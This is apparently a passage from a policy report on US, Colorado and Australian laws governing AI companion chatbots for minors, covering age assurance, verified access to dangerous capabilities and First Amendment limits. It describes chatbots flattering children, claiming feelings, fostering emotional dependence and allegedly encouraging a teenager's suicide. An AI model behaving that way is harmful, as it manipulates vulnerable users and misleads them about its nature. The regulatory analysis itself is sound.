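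A regulator that approves a feature before release may also be reluctant to admit later that it was harmful, and the company will cite the approval in its defense. Reviews take time and expert staff. Large companies could absorb the delay more easily than small ones, and children would wait longer for useful features as well as harmful ones. Someone also has to decide which features count as high risk. Posos Devrani, who favors stronger rules, asks whose standards would apply and for which children, since existing frameworks mostly reflect childhood and markets in the richer countries of the Global North.

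These objections count more against relying on a single approval than against testing before launch. Regulators could first approve a limited release with specified measures of harm and an expiry date. The company would offer the new memory feature to a few thousand randomly chosen teenagers whose families agree, compare them with similar users who don't have it, and expand the release only if the results are acceptable. The trial would also supply some of the causal evidence now missing. Detecting a slow harm such as dependence would still take months, and an AI company may replace the underlying model before the trial ends.

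## What do the new chatbot laws require of a model's behavior?

The new chatbot laws in California, New York and Colorado limit what a chatbot may say to a child, but unlike Wood's proposal, they don't require a regulator's approval before release. California also requires risk assessments and audits, while New York relies almost entirely on a list of prohibited features.

### California's first chatbot law

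California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to any system that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that this includes systems that companies did not design for companionship.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, and video game characters that can talk only about the game. It also exempts voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to provoke an emotional response. The talking bear would probably not qualify for the speaker exemption, since a child is supposed to become attached to it.

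Under the law's main safety duty, a companion chatbot may not talk to users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

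From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. The figures will be hard to interpret, because a chatbot that makes few referrals may have few users in distress or may be failing to recognize them.

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But the law does not address flattery or emotional dependence. An operator could show every required notice on time while its chatbot told a lonely teenager that nobody else understood him.

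### The bill the governor vetoed

A second California bill, AB 1064, would have gone much further by prohibiting companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of specified harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions (California Legislature, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments*, 2025).

This test would have been hard for a general-purpose model to meet. A developer can make harmful replies rare, but it can seldom show that a model is incapable of producing them, and users often find ways around safeguards. A company that read the bill cautiously might have excluded everyone under 18.

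Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill for this reason. In his veto message, included in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but said the state should not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". He promised to work with legislators on a new bill based on SB 243. The following year he signed Adam's Law, under which compliance depends on what an operator did to prevent harm, not on whether its chatbot is capable of causing it.

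### What Adam's Law requires before release

Adam's Law, or SB 1119, places most of its duties on operators that allow children to use their chatbots. An operator that keeps children out only has to determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so.

Before an operator releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, it must assess four kinds of harm that a child might suffer from using it:

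- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm
- highly offensive intrusions on legally protected privacy
- unlawful discrimination

Under the statute, a modification is substantial if it "materially changes" how the chatbot functions or performs (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Replacing the underlying model would usually count, even if the app looked the same to users, though British law is less clear on this point. An operator can complete one assessment for a group of comparable chatbots and can reuse an assessment done under another law if the scope is similar.

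The operator must publish a child safety policy that describes in general terms how the chatbot is designed to prevent these harms and what it does when it detects one. The operator doesn't have to publish the assessment or send it to the state, so parents won't be able to read the test results behind the safeguards.

### Duties during use

The crisis protocol in Adam's Law is more specific than the one in SB 243. If an operator determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline, or do both. It may not notify the parent if this could put the child at risk of serious harm. If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, and it has not already given notice under this protocol, it must notify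 a parent where practicable. An operator that has given notice under the protocol or learned of such harm must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, so that the evidence remains available to the family.

Some protections are default settings that only a parent can change. By default, the chatbot can't use earlier conversations in new ones or send push notifications. A child can spend no more than an hour in one session and two hours a day across all of the operator's companion chatbots. For 16- and 17-year-olds, memory may be on by default if the operator has effective controls to keep it from weakening the safety measures.

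Parents must be able to adjust each of these settings and to block a child under 16 entirely. The operator must also promote the controls through reminders and tutorials. If no parent links an account, the protective settings stay in place. This avoids a weakness of many existing parental controls, which do nothing until a parent turns them on.

Adam's Law also lists 14 behaviors that operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent. Several concern physical and mental health. A chatbot should not encourage a child to self-harm or drink alcohol, try to diagnose or treat the child (unless it is a regulated medical device), or discourage the child from telling an adult about a health worry. The list also covers sexual material, noncompliant advertising and advice on getting around parental controls.

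Most of the remaining requirements concern the chatbot's relationship with the child. The chatbot should not express romantic interest, claim to be conscious or capable of emotion, or claim to understand the child because of a special bond. It should not use excessive flattery, encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discourage breaks. It also should not ask for gifts or purchases as a condition of continuing the relationship.

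Operators must take these measures whatever their risk assessment finds. An operator that concludes in good faith that flattery rarely causes severe psychological harm must still take reasonable measures against excessive flattery. This limits the damage a weak assessment can do. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, by contrast, a company that rates a risk as low may have to do little to mitigate it.

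### Audits, penalties and a six-month gap

An independent auditor must examine an operator's compliance by January 1, 2029, or before the operator first offers a companion chatbot, whichever is later. Further audits follow every two years. The operator also needs an audit before it releases a substantial modification that it has assessed as riskier for children. Because the operator makes this assessment itself, it has some reason to find that a new model is no riskier than the last.

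The lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. The attorney general receives a summary and can obtain the full report only "for cause", while the public gets a shorter summary. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue only if the child suffered actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". They can sue over a failed crisis protocol, a missing default setting or a lack of reasonable measures against the listed behaviors, but not over a missing risk assessment.

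Adam's Law leaves a six-month gap in the special rules for minors. It removes SB 243's versions, including the three-hour reminders and the measures against sexual images, on January 1, 2027, but the replacements don't begin until July 1. On the wording GovBuddy reproduces, an operator could drop the reminders in January without breaking either statute, although the suicide protocol would still apply. The gap may be a drafting mistake, since the law contains no reason for giving children fewer protections during those months.

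### New York's twelve prohibitions

New York's law, S9051B, covers any generative AI system that holds a conversation and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". Unlike California's definition, it does not ask whether the system can meet a user's social needs, so it covers nearly every general assistant. The law makes it unlawful to provide minors with design features that do any of the following:

1. suggest that the chatbot is a human or living character, or that it experiences human emotions
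2. state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
3. present outputs as its personal opinions or as emotional appeals, even if the user asked for them
4. flatter the user or engage in sycophancy
5. raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote
6. use health information or other personal matters from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before
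7. deceive minors about its mechanical and non-sentient nature
8. simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation
9. promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
10. encourage secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help from professionals and suitable adults
11. put user engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
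12. produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material

New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), as introduced in January, would have barred chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me". Legislators dropped that clause and broadened the one on flattery, which had applied only when a chatbot put flattery ahead of the user's safety, to cover flattery of any kind in the final law.

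They also removed families' right to sue and a presumption about causation. If a child had come to harm after a chatbot encouraged the harmful conduct, the company would have had to show that the chatbot did not contribute. Now only the attorney general can enforce the law, and can seek both penalties and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The destruction remedy raises the same difficulties as the FTC's model deletion orders.

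| | California: Adam's Law | New York: S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for behavior | Reasonable measures against 14 behaviors | No features that produce the prohibited outputs |
| Duty to assess risks before release | Yes | No |
| Independent audit | Yes, with the first due by 2029 for existing operators | No |
| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm | The attorney general |
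| Maximum civil penalty | $5,000 or $15,000 per affected child for each violation | $25,000 per violation |
| Start of main duties | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

### A tutor says "I missed you"

Suppose a 13-year-old opens a math tutoring app after two weeks away, and the AI tutor writes, "I missed you! Ready for some fractions?"

In California, the company might argue that its math tutor isn't a companion chatbot because it can't meet a child's social needs, but the tutor's greeting, which says it missed the student, would count against that argument. If the law applies, the most relevant clause is the one on claiming to be capable of emotion, since the greeting implies that the tutor has feelings. The greeting might also count as a hint that the student should come back more often.

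A prosecutor would then have to look at what the company did to prevent such greetings. If it had instructed the model not to claim feelings, tested it with simulated returning students and reviewed samples of real conversations, one such greeting would probably not put it in breach. A company that had never considered the problem could owe a penalty for negligence. The girl's parents would be unlikely to win their own lawsuit, because a single odd greeting rarely causes serious emotional distress.

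California's default settings would limit the harm even if the tutor still used the greeting. Push notifications would be off, so the tutor could not send "I missed you" to the student's phone during the holiday. It could recognize her account and grade level, but it could not bring up what she had said about her parents' divorce.

New York's law leads to a quicker answer. The tutor has suggested that it experiences human emotions and has arguably implied a personal relationship. The company's tests and instructions are no defense. The company could claim the exemption for tools that solely provide research or technical assistance, but it requires the tool to be "unable to respond" on other topics. If the tutor greeted every returning student this way, the company also could not easily deny that the greeting is a "design feature."

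The size of the penalty is less certain. Suppose 10,000 children in each state receive the greeting once. California's maximum for one negligent violation would be $50 million, because the penalty is calculated per affected child. New York's statute doesn't specify how to count violations, so the maximum there could be $250 million if every greeting is a violation, or $25,000 if the greeting feature counts as one. A court in either state would probably impose less than the maximum.

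An outcome rule suits this case fairly well, because the sentence is false and a tutor doesn't need to say it. "Welcome back. Ready for some fractions?" would work just as well for the girl.

The weakness of New York's approach is that even careful companies will commit some violations, because language models vary their replies. If a chatbot tutor has a million conversations a day and claims to have feelings in one of every 100,000, it will do so ten times a day. California's reasonable-measures test can distinguish the company behind this tutor from one whose tutor tells everyone "I missed you." In New York, that distinction would depend on the attorney general's discretion.

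### Where ordinary conversation ends

Gluck objects that New York's law does not make clear where ordinary responsiveness becomes prohibited behavior. This objection is weak in the case of "I missed you" but much stronger for other things a tutor might say. The law prohibits outputs that imply a professional relationship, so "I'm your math tutor" could be unlawful. If a student asks which of two opening paragraphs is better, the answer "I prefer the second" sounds like a personal opinion. A history app that answers questions in the voice of Abraham Lincoln suggests that it is a human character.

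The clause on emotions is also hard to apply. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a RAND study which found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. If a boy writes that he has failed his exam, a chatbot that asks how he is feeling, as a considerate person would, might go "beyond a direct response" to his message. A company worried about the penalty could make its chatbot ignore signs of distress that it ought to notice.

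Industry groups raised similar objections before the bill passed. Sepe (2026), writing for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said the bill's "vague and subjective definitions" would discourage AI products that benefit young people. He wanted the law to protect only children under 13. The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the bill covered homework tools and coding assistants that don't pose the dangers of companion apps. Legislators later added the exemption for research and technical assistance, but it doesn't cover a homework tool that can discuss anything else.

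The sponsors answered mainly by pointing to the harm. Assemblymember Alex Bores said legislators had to act to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). In the Assembly debate, he argued that companies that can't make chatbots safe for children should not offer them to children (Citizen Portal, *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill, restricting certain chatbot features for minors*). Gonzalez defended the law as "real guardrails on how chatbots talk to children" (LaCasse).

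Bores argues that when a chatbot's safety is uncertain, it is fairer for the company to be too cautious than for a child to be hurt, because the company chose to sell the product and can test it. This is persuasive for a chatbot that might encourage suicide, but less so for one that might say which of two paragraphs it prefers, because caution there deprives children of something useful and protects them from very little. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he feared that kind of loss.

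New York's attorney general could resolve much of this by writing regulations, which the law permits but doesn't require. The office already knows the bill well. *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from Common Sense Media, which supported the bill, says the sponsors wrote it with Attorney General Letitia James. A regulation could state that a tutor may call itself a tutor and give feedback on schoolwork. Clearer wording might also help the state if a company challenges the law as unconstitutionally vague. But companies must comply from January 1, 2027, whether or not the regulations are ready.

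The two states' approaches suit different behaviors. A flat ban on claiming to be human works because the claim is easy to recognize and a child loses almost nothing without it. California's reasonable-measures duty is better suited to flattery and emotional support, because these are matters of degree and children benefit from some encouragement and sympathy. However, the duty makes violations harder to prove.

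### Colorado and Australia

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, signed on May 29, 2026, falls between the two. Its duties begin on January 1, 2027. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026) explains that operators must estimate users' ages, tell users they are talking to an AI, and maintain a protocol for suicidal users. They may not give minors incentives to use the service more, or present it to anyone as a licensed health care, legal, mental health or dietary professional. They must also report to the state every year from July 2027.

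The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* mandates "technically feasible measures" to prevent a chatbot from producing sexual content or statements that "simulate emotional dependence". A chatbot tutor's "I missed you" fits that second description well, because it implies that the tutor needs the student.

Technical feasibility could be a stricter standard than California's reasonableness, because a measure may be technically possible but so expensive that a court would consider it unreasonable to require. Under a feasibility standard, the duty also grows as the technology improves. If developers find a reliable way to train models not to express dependence, a company that doesn't use it will have a harder time defending itself.

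Colorado also has to decide which products its law covers. The law exempts services limited to a "narrow and discrete topic", and the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF 2026) asked the state to clarify what that means. A math tutoring chatbot seems to qualify, but it might not if it also chats about the student's weekend. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules on August 11 to clarify and implement the law.

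Australia regulates AI companions through codes drafted by industry bodies and registered in 2025 by the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator. The rules for companion chatbots took effect in March 2026. They aim to keep children from particular kinds of material, such as sexually explicit conversations and encouragement of self-harm, and they require age checks where the risk is high. A company that ignores them can be penalized up to A$49.5 million.

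The Australian codes avoid most of New York's problems with wording, because a regulator can identify a sexually explicit conversation more easily than a sycophantic one. They also regulate less of the relationship between chatbot and user. A chatbot tutor that told a student every day how much it missed her, without mentioning sex or self-harm, would not produce the kinds of material the codes mainly cover.

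### Who has to comply

The American laws put their duties on the operator. A tutoring company that rents its model from a frontier developer must therefore prevent the "I missed you" greeting, even if the model learned it during the developer's training.

New York's chatbot bill, as introduced, would have held developers responsible as well as operators. It defined a "chatbot developer" as anyone who directly or indirectly creates the system, and it would have let injured families sue both the developer and the operator. Legislators removed the definition and the right to sue before passing the bill. The final law can still apply to a developer that provides the chatbot itself, or to individuals who control the operator's compliance, but it does not appear to cover an independent company that only supplies a model.

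The operator, here the tutoring company, is a sensible place to start because it knows that its users are children, writes the instructions that set the tutor's personality, and can filter replies. The developer may have thousands of business customers and not know which ones serve 13-year-olds.

But the operator may not be able to meet its duties without the developer's help. If the developer announced that it would retire the current model in two months, California would require the tutoring company to assess the replacement for risks to children before switching. The company could test how the new model greets students, but it would know little about how the developer trained the model or what problems it had already found. Adam's Law gives the company no right to that information. A large customer could demand test results in its contract, but a small one would probably have to accept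 the developer's standard terms.

The audit rules widen this gap. If the tutoring company earns less than $500 million a year, it needs no audit before 2032. Its supplier may earn far more, but Adam's Law doesn't require the supplier to be audited for a tutor that another company operates. A model could therefore reach many children through small apps without an independent auditor examining any of those apps.

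A general assistant such as ChatGPT presents fewer problems because OpenAI both trains the models and operates the product, so the company responsible for what the assistant tells a child can also change the model's training. OpenAI would have to write the risk assessment, and its auditor could ask for the documents needed to check it. Since the laws cover chatbots based on their social abilities or conversational interface, OpenAI could not avoid them by calling the assistant a productivity tool.

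The company could comply without changing the model for everyone. It could identify minors' accounts and give the model stricter instructions for those conversations, with a filter to catch mistakes. This would be quicker than retraining and would leave adults with the memory and opinions they are used to. But the same model could continue to flatter adults, and other companies could build products on it with weaker safeguards. Reducing flattery during training would protect all of these users, but none of the three state laws requires this.

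## Should protection depend on the user's age?

A developer can train flattery out of its model without knowing its users' ages. But most duties in the new chatbot laws protect only minors, so they work only if the company can tell who is a minor. Some children's laws let companies avoid this problem by giving everyone the protections meant for children.

### Check ages or protect everyone

The UK design code lets companies either check users' ages or apply its standards to everyone, according to the ICO's *Age appropriate application*. The ICO's stricter earlier draft, *Age appropriate design code for public consultation*, would have applied them to all users unless a company had "robust age-verification mechanisms". In the final version, a low-risk service can use a weaker check, and the ICO's *FAQs on the 15 standards of the Children’s code* list self-declaration as an option. *Comply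 with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online* says that a company that isn't sure enough of its users' ages can also reduce the risks from its use of data.

California's 2022 design code similarly requires a company to estimate children's ages with reasonable certainty or extend children's privacy protections to all consumers. An earlier version of Adam's Law also let operators choose between verifying ages and applying most of the child protections to everyone, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. But a press release from the office of California State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the state's first chatbot law, lists "mandatory age assurance" among the bill's requirements. If that describes the final law correctly, operators must check ages even if they apply the child protections to everyone.

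Whether protection depends on age affects a company's incentive to learn its users' ages. COPPA, for general-audience services, and California's first chatbot law gave companies a reason not to ask, because special duties began only when an operator knew that a user was a child. According to CalMatters, Adam's Law deletes the California duties that depended on this knowledge. If a company has to treat every user of unknown age as a child, it has a reason to ask.

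The cost of extending a protection to adults depends on the protection. An AI company could turn off messages like "I've been thinking about your chorus" for everyone, and few adults would complain. If it limited every adult to an hour per session, it would lose paying customers, so it would rather check ages. The checks themselves are cheap. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that the median service paid an outside firm about £0.06 per check. Losing users costs more. Traffic fell sharply at pornography sites that introduced checks in July 2025.

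A company can also ban children but check ages badly. In *Children Are Not the Enemy*, Ramokapane, Huan and colleagues (2026) argue that many platforms responded to COPPA by excluding children under 13 but relying on self-reported ages, so people blamed children for lying rather than platforms for their weak safeguards. The choice therefore protects children only if the law also sets a standard for age checks.

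### How companies establish age

Self-declaration is the weakest method, because a child only has to type a false birth date. Ofcom lists seven methods that can be "highly effective" if a company sets them up properly. Some use another organization's records. A bank or mobile network can confirm that a customer is an adult, and a credit card is evidence of age because British lenders issue them only to adults. A company can also match a selfie to an identity document, estimate age from an email address, or accept a check that a digital identity service has already done.

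The seventh method, facial age estimation, is the most common. Software estimates a person's age from an image of their face. In 2024 tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the most accurate algorithm was off by an average of 3.1 years on visa photos, so a 16-year-old could easily pass for 18. Companies can allow for this error by setting a "challenge age" above the legal limit, such as 21, and requiring a second check for anyone who appears younger. With a higher challenge age, fewer children get through, but more young adults have to show documents. Just over a third of the services that Ofcom found using facial estimation had no challenge age.

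Ofcom's report gives no error rate for each method, and the companies' own figures can mislead. Of the users they had checked, four dating services later identified fewer than 0.04% as under 18. Yet 12% of online 15- to 17-year-olds visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps in December 2025, the same share as before the duties began. They spent an average of one to four hours on each, which suggests that some got in. The December panel included only 118 teenagers, so the 12% is a rough estimate, but the services may have identified so few children because they rarely detect the ones they let through.

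Operating systems can supply an age signal to every app on a device. California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires a developer to request this signal when a user downloads and opens its app. According to the California Legislature, the developer then counts as knowing the user's age range "even if the developer willfully disregards the signal". The user doesn't have to show each app a document, and the app receives an age range instead of a birth date. But under the act as passed in 2025, the signal is based on the age someone enters when setting up the device, which nobody has to verify. The signal works well if a parent sets up a child's phone honestly, but it can be wrong when a child uses a family tablet registered to an adult.

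Age prediction, which Ofcom calls age inference, estimates a person's age from their behavior on the service. The policy writer Anton Leicht reports in *AI & Child Safety* that OpenAI has announced plans to detect users' ages automatically and adjust ChatGPT's content to match. A chatbot has plenty of evidence about a user's age. The 14-year-old with the song lyrics may mention his homework, his teacher and his next birthday, though a parent or a teacher may also mention homework.

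The software needs time to determine whether a user is an adult, so it can't stop a child from signing up. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) therefore rules it out for enforcing minimum ages. On services that children may use, Ofcom expects companies to protect every user whom the software has not yet identified as an adult, even one who claimed to be 18. Under this approach, the assistant would treat the boy as a child from the first night.

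Ofcom also tested how well age prediction works on four social media services. It compared the number of users who received child protections with its own estimates of how many children used each service. Some companies' numbers were consistently lower than Ofcom's, which suggests they missed a significant share of the children. Only Ofcom's estimates included people who browse without an account, which may explain part of the gap.

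### Why one survey finds 5% and another finds 32%

In Ofcom's research, about 5% of children said they had bypassed age restrictions. The figure was 32% in *Are children safer online?*, a survey by Internet Matters, and higher still in *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a BMG Research survey that the UK government commissioned.

| Survey | Children | What counted | Period | Share |
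|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, media use | Aged 13 to 17 | Getting around checks such as face scans, photo ID or card details | Past 12 months | 5% |
| Ofcom, VPNs | 2,167 aged 11 to 17 | Using a VPN, which can hide a user's location, to reach age-restricted content or features | Past 6 months | 5% |
| Internet Matters | 1,270 aged 9 to 16 | Any of several ways around an age limit, including fake birth dates and borrowed logins | Past 2 months | 32% |
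| BMG Research | 2,299 aged 11 to 17 | Getting around any age check, including a tick box | Ever | 39% |

Internet Matters surveyed younger children than Ofcom did and asked about a shorter period. Both differences should have made its figure lower, so they don't explain why the two figures conflict.

Most of the gap comes from what each survey counted. In the Internet Matters survey, 13% of children had entered a fake birth date, 9% had used someone else's login and 8% had used someone else's device. Ofcom's media survey asked about stronger checks. Fewer children in the Internet Matters survey had used methods that could defeat such checks, with 6% having used someone else's ID and 3% a random photo to pass a face check. These figures are close to Ofcom's 5%. BMG Research also concluded that most of the bypassing that children reported involved self-declaration.

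The wording and setting of the questions probably affect children's answers too. Internet Matters gave children a list of methods, which can remind them of things they have done. Ofcom conducted some of its media interviews face to face, and it warns that children may be reluctant to admit bypassing a check.

Ofcom's 5% is also a share of all the children it asked, including those who had never faced a strong check. In BMG Research's survey, only 45% had faced one. If the same was true of Ofcom's sample, the rate among children who had faced a strong check would be closer to 11%.

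The Age Verification Providers Association argues in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that a fake birth date shows "the absence" of age assurance, not its failure, and that lending a child a login is "collusion". The association represents companies that sell age checks, but it is right that these cases reveal little about the technology. They do show how rules that depend on age can fail. If the boy gets the adult version of an assistant by entering 1990 as his birth year, he loses his protections however good a face scan would have been. Internet Matters' figure is therefore the better guide to how often age-based protection fails, though Ofcom's is better for estimating how often children defeat strong checks.

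### Privacy and displacement

A strong age check often requires sensitive data. Ofcom reports that Discord, a chat platform, used a customer service firm to review appeals about users' ages, and that a breach may have exposed about 70,000 users' government ID photos. Deleting face scans promptly would not have protected those ID photos. Software that estimates age from selfies misjudges some adults, who then need another way to prove their age, so a system based on selfies can still end up collecting passports.

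Companies can limit the privacy risk of age checks. Two social media services told Ofcom that they process the data on the user's device, and several pornography sites receive only a pass or fail result from the firm that does the check. Age prediction requires no document from most users, but an AI company that uses it has to analyze adults' private conversations as well as children's. Giving every user the same protections avoids both privacy problems because the company doesn't need to know anyone's age.

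Age checks can also push children toward less careful services. Ofcom tracked the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each, between October 2025 and March 2026, and found that 8% visited a pornography site. About half of those children visited only sites with age checks, and 87% of all visits lasted less than 30 seconds, so the checks seem to have turned many children away. However, 47% of the sites they visited had no checks. Five children visited pornography sites in Ofcom's studies both before and after the checks began, and four of them visited more sites afterward, possibly looking for one that would let them in.

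Leicht expects the same with AI, as children move from large developers' chatbots to cruder ones with fewer safeguards. This is plausible, since 37% of children in the BMG Research survey said they had picked a website, app or game because it had no age check. Giving everyone the same protections would remove that reason to leave, though a child who wants romance or flattery might still go elsewhere.

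### Rules for children or rules for everyone

The case for rules that cover only children starts with the fact that children are more vulnerable. A 13-year-old has less experience of being manipulated than most adults and may find it harder to recognize when a chatbot is using flattery to keep him talking. Adults also have a stronger claim to make their own choices. Someone who wants a flirtatious companion or a four-hour conversation can reasonably object to limits designed for a 13-year-old. American courts have long let states keep some material from minors that adults have a right to see, so laws that cover only children are easier to defend in court.

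Such rules also have broad public support, which few other AI proposals come close to matching. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* cites a poll in which 90% of Americans wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI harms ahead of growth in the technology sector.

Leicht agrees that the issue has unusual political force but thinks narrow laws would waste it. He wrote his essay after news of a teenager's suicide that ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged. His main claims are that age limits fail, shift blame to families, and use up political support that could have produced wider regulation.

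Leicht's first claim, that age limits "exist everywhere and really work nowhere", is too strong. Ofcom's tracking suggests that good checks do keep some children out. Later surveys also give little support to his view that minors accounted for much of the surge in VPN downloads after the UK introduced its checks. One by YouGov for the VPN Trust Initiative (2026), an industry group, found that about 1% of children aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN to reach content meant for older people. The group has an interest in a low figure, but Ofcom's figures are also low. Leicht's claim about displacement is better supported.

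His point about blame is stronger. Once a company has an age gate, it can answer any complaint by saying the child lied or the parents let it happen. The age-check industry has already responded this way. When Internet Matters found that 17% of parents had actively helped their child past a check, the association of age-check providers called for "stronger social norms and clearer parental guidance". Some of those parents had made a sensible decision about a game they knew. A law can limit this excuse by requiring safeguards that still work when the company gets someone's age wrong.

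The claim about political support is the hardest to test. Leicht thinks developers favor narrow fixes because they expect the pressure for regulation to fade once a child safety law passes. New York has both a chatbot law and a law on frontier developers, so one doesn't rule out the other. But one state's experience can't show whether a child safety law makes wider regulation harder to pass elsewhere.

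Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics who studies children's lives online, questions whether age is the right dividing line. She told Transformer that adults are "equally vulnerable to manipulation and persuasion" and would also benefit from limits on flattery. Even if adults are somewhat less vulnerable, her point holds for protections that burden them little. Adam's Law stops covering users when they turn 18, but a chatbot that flatters them at 17 will flatter them just as well after that.

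Legislators could therefore divide protections by what adults would lose under them. Almost nobody benefits from a chatbot that falsely claims to be human or praises bad work, so a rule against either could cover everyone. Session limits and bans on romantic talk restrict things some adults want, so those rules need an age check. California's first chatbot law partly follows this pattern. The law firm ZwillGen explains that the law's required notice that a chatbot is an AI covers users of any age, while other duties apply only to minors. This division would also make errors in age checks less harmful, because a child mistaken for an adult would keep the most important protections.

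Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told Transformer that he worries about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". He would prefer federal rules that require frontier companies to be transparent about their safety practices and to have audits of how well those practices work, with risks to children as one part of the framework. A developer could then test a model once for flattery, self-harm advice and help with weapons, under one standard of evidence.

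Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety, is more optimistic about starting with children. He told Transformer that concern for children had brought safety into a debate about AI that was otherwise only about beating China. He also wants AI products audited for safety before children use them, and compares the audits to crash tests for car seats. Audits would help with Brundage's problem if legislators wrote the rules broadly enough to cover other risks later. A law that created only an age gate would give legislators no audit rules to extend.

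### Could verified access play the part of age?

The worst risks from frontier models don't depend on how old the user is. If a model can find security flaws in a hospital's software, the danger comes from what someone does with them, and a 40-year-old criminal is more of a threat than a curious teenager.

The nearest counterpart to an age check is verified access. A developer would withhold the dangerous capability by default and offer it only to users with a confirmed identity and need, such as the hospital's security team. As with the UK code's standard on age, everyone gets the restricted version unless the company has good evidence about the user. The incentives are also similar, because a developer that wants to sell the capability has a reason to pay for good checks, and one that finds them too expensive can leave the restriction on for everyone.

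Some lessons from age checks apply here too. A developer could borrow the idea of a challenge age and send doubtful applicants to a second check. It would also have to address shared accounts, since a security engineer can lend out a login as easily as a parent can. It would need to handle appeals securely as well, because documents proving that someone works at a hospital are worth stealing.

A birth certificate can establish a person's age, but no document records what they intend to do. A developer can confirm that an applicant is a biologist at a university, but that biologist may still want to hurt people. Such verification makes misuse less likely and easier to trace, but it can't establish that someone is trustworthy.

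Age checks and checks on dangerous capabilities also differ in how much harm a single failure can do. A child who gets past an age check is usually the main victim, so a system that stops 95% of attempts does a lot of good. If a capability could cause mass casualties, one person getting past the check may be enough to cause them. Withholding the most dangerous capabilities from everyone may be the only safe option, even though it also denies them to people working on defenses.

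Verified access also requires someone to control who can use the model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy without permission, so a determined user can avoid the checks, just as children found pornography sites that had none. Verifying users does even less to prevent harm by an agent working alone overnight, because the danger comes from the model's own behavior and the company that set it to work may have passed every check.

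## What does the US Constitution allow such laws to demand?

Courts can block an American law that conflicts with the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, whether the law protects only children or everyone. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, has used the amendment to challenge child safety laws in many states. In December 2022 it sued over California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, and in the case's two appeals, judges explained in detail what a design code may and may not require.

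### The tests a court applies

A court first asks whether a law regulates speech and, if so, whether the law depends on the content of that speech. A town's ban on loudspeakers after 10 p.m. applies whatever the message, but a ban on playing political speeches over loudspeakers depends on content. The government can also violate the First Amendment by forcing people to speak, though courts are more lenient when a law requires a business to state plain facts about what it sells.

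| What the law does | What the state must show |
|---|---|
| Restricts speech because of its content, or makes people give opinions on a controversial issue | Strict scrutiny: the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means |
| Burdens speech regardless of its content | Intermediate scrutiny: the law serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary |
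| Makes a business disclose uncontroversial facts about what it sells | A lenient test: the law is a reasonable way to serve a legitimate interest |
| Regulates conduct that expresses nothing | A rational reason for the law |

Few laws survive strict scrutiny, so the outcome often depends on which row the court chooses.

A law can also be unconstitutional because it is too vague. People of ordinary intelligence must be able to tell what it forbids, and it must not leave officials free to punish whomever they like. Courts apply this test more strictly when a law affects speech, because people who are unsure of the limits tend to say less.

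NetChoice usually brings facial challenges, which claim that a law is unconstitutional in general. The Supreme Court made these harder to win in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The case concerned Florida and Texas laws that, according to *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (Masnick, 2026), told social media companies "they couldn't moderate political content". Under *Moody*, a court must first work out everything a law applies to, then decide which of those applications violate the First Amendment. The challenger wins only if these substantially outweigh the constitutional applications.

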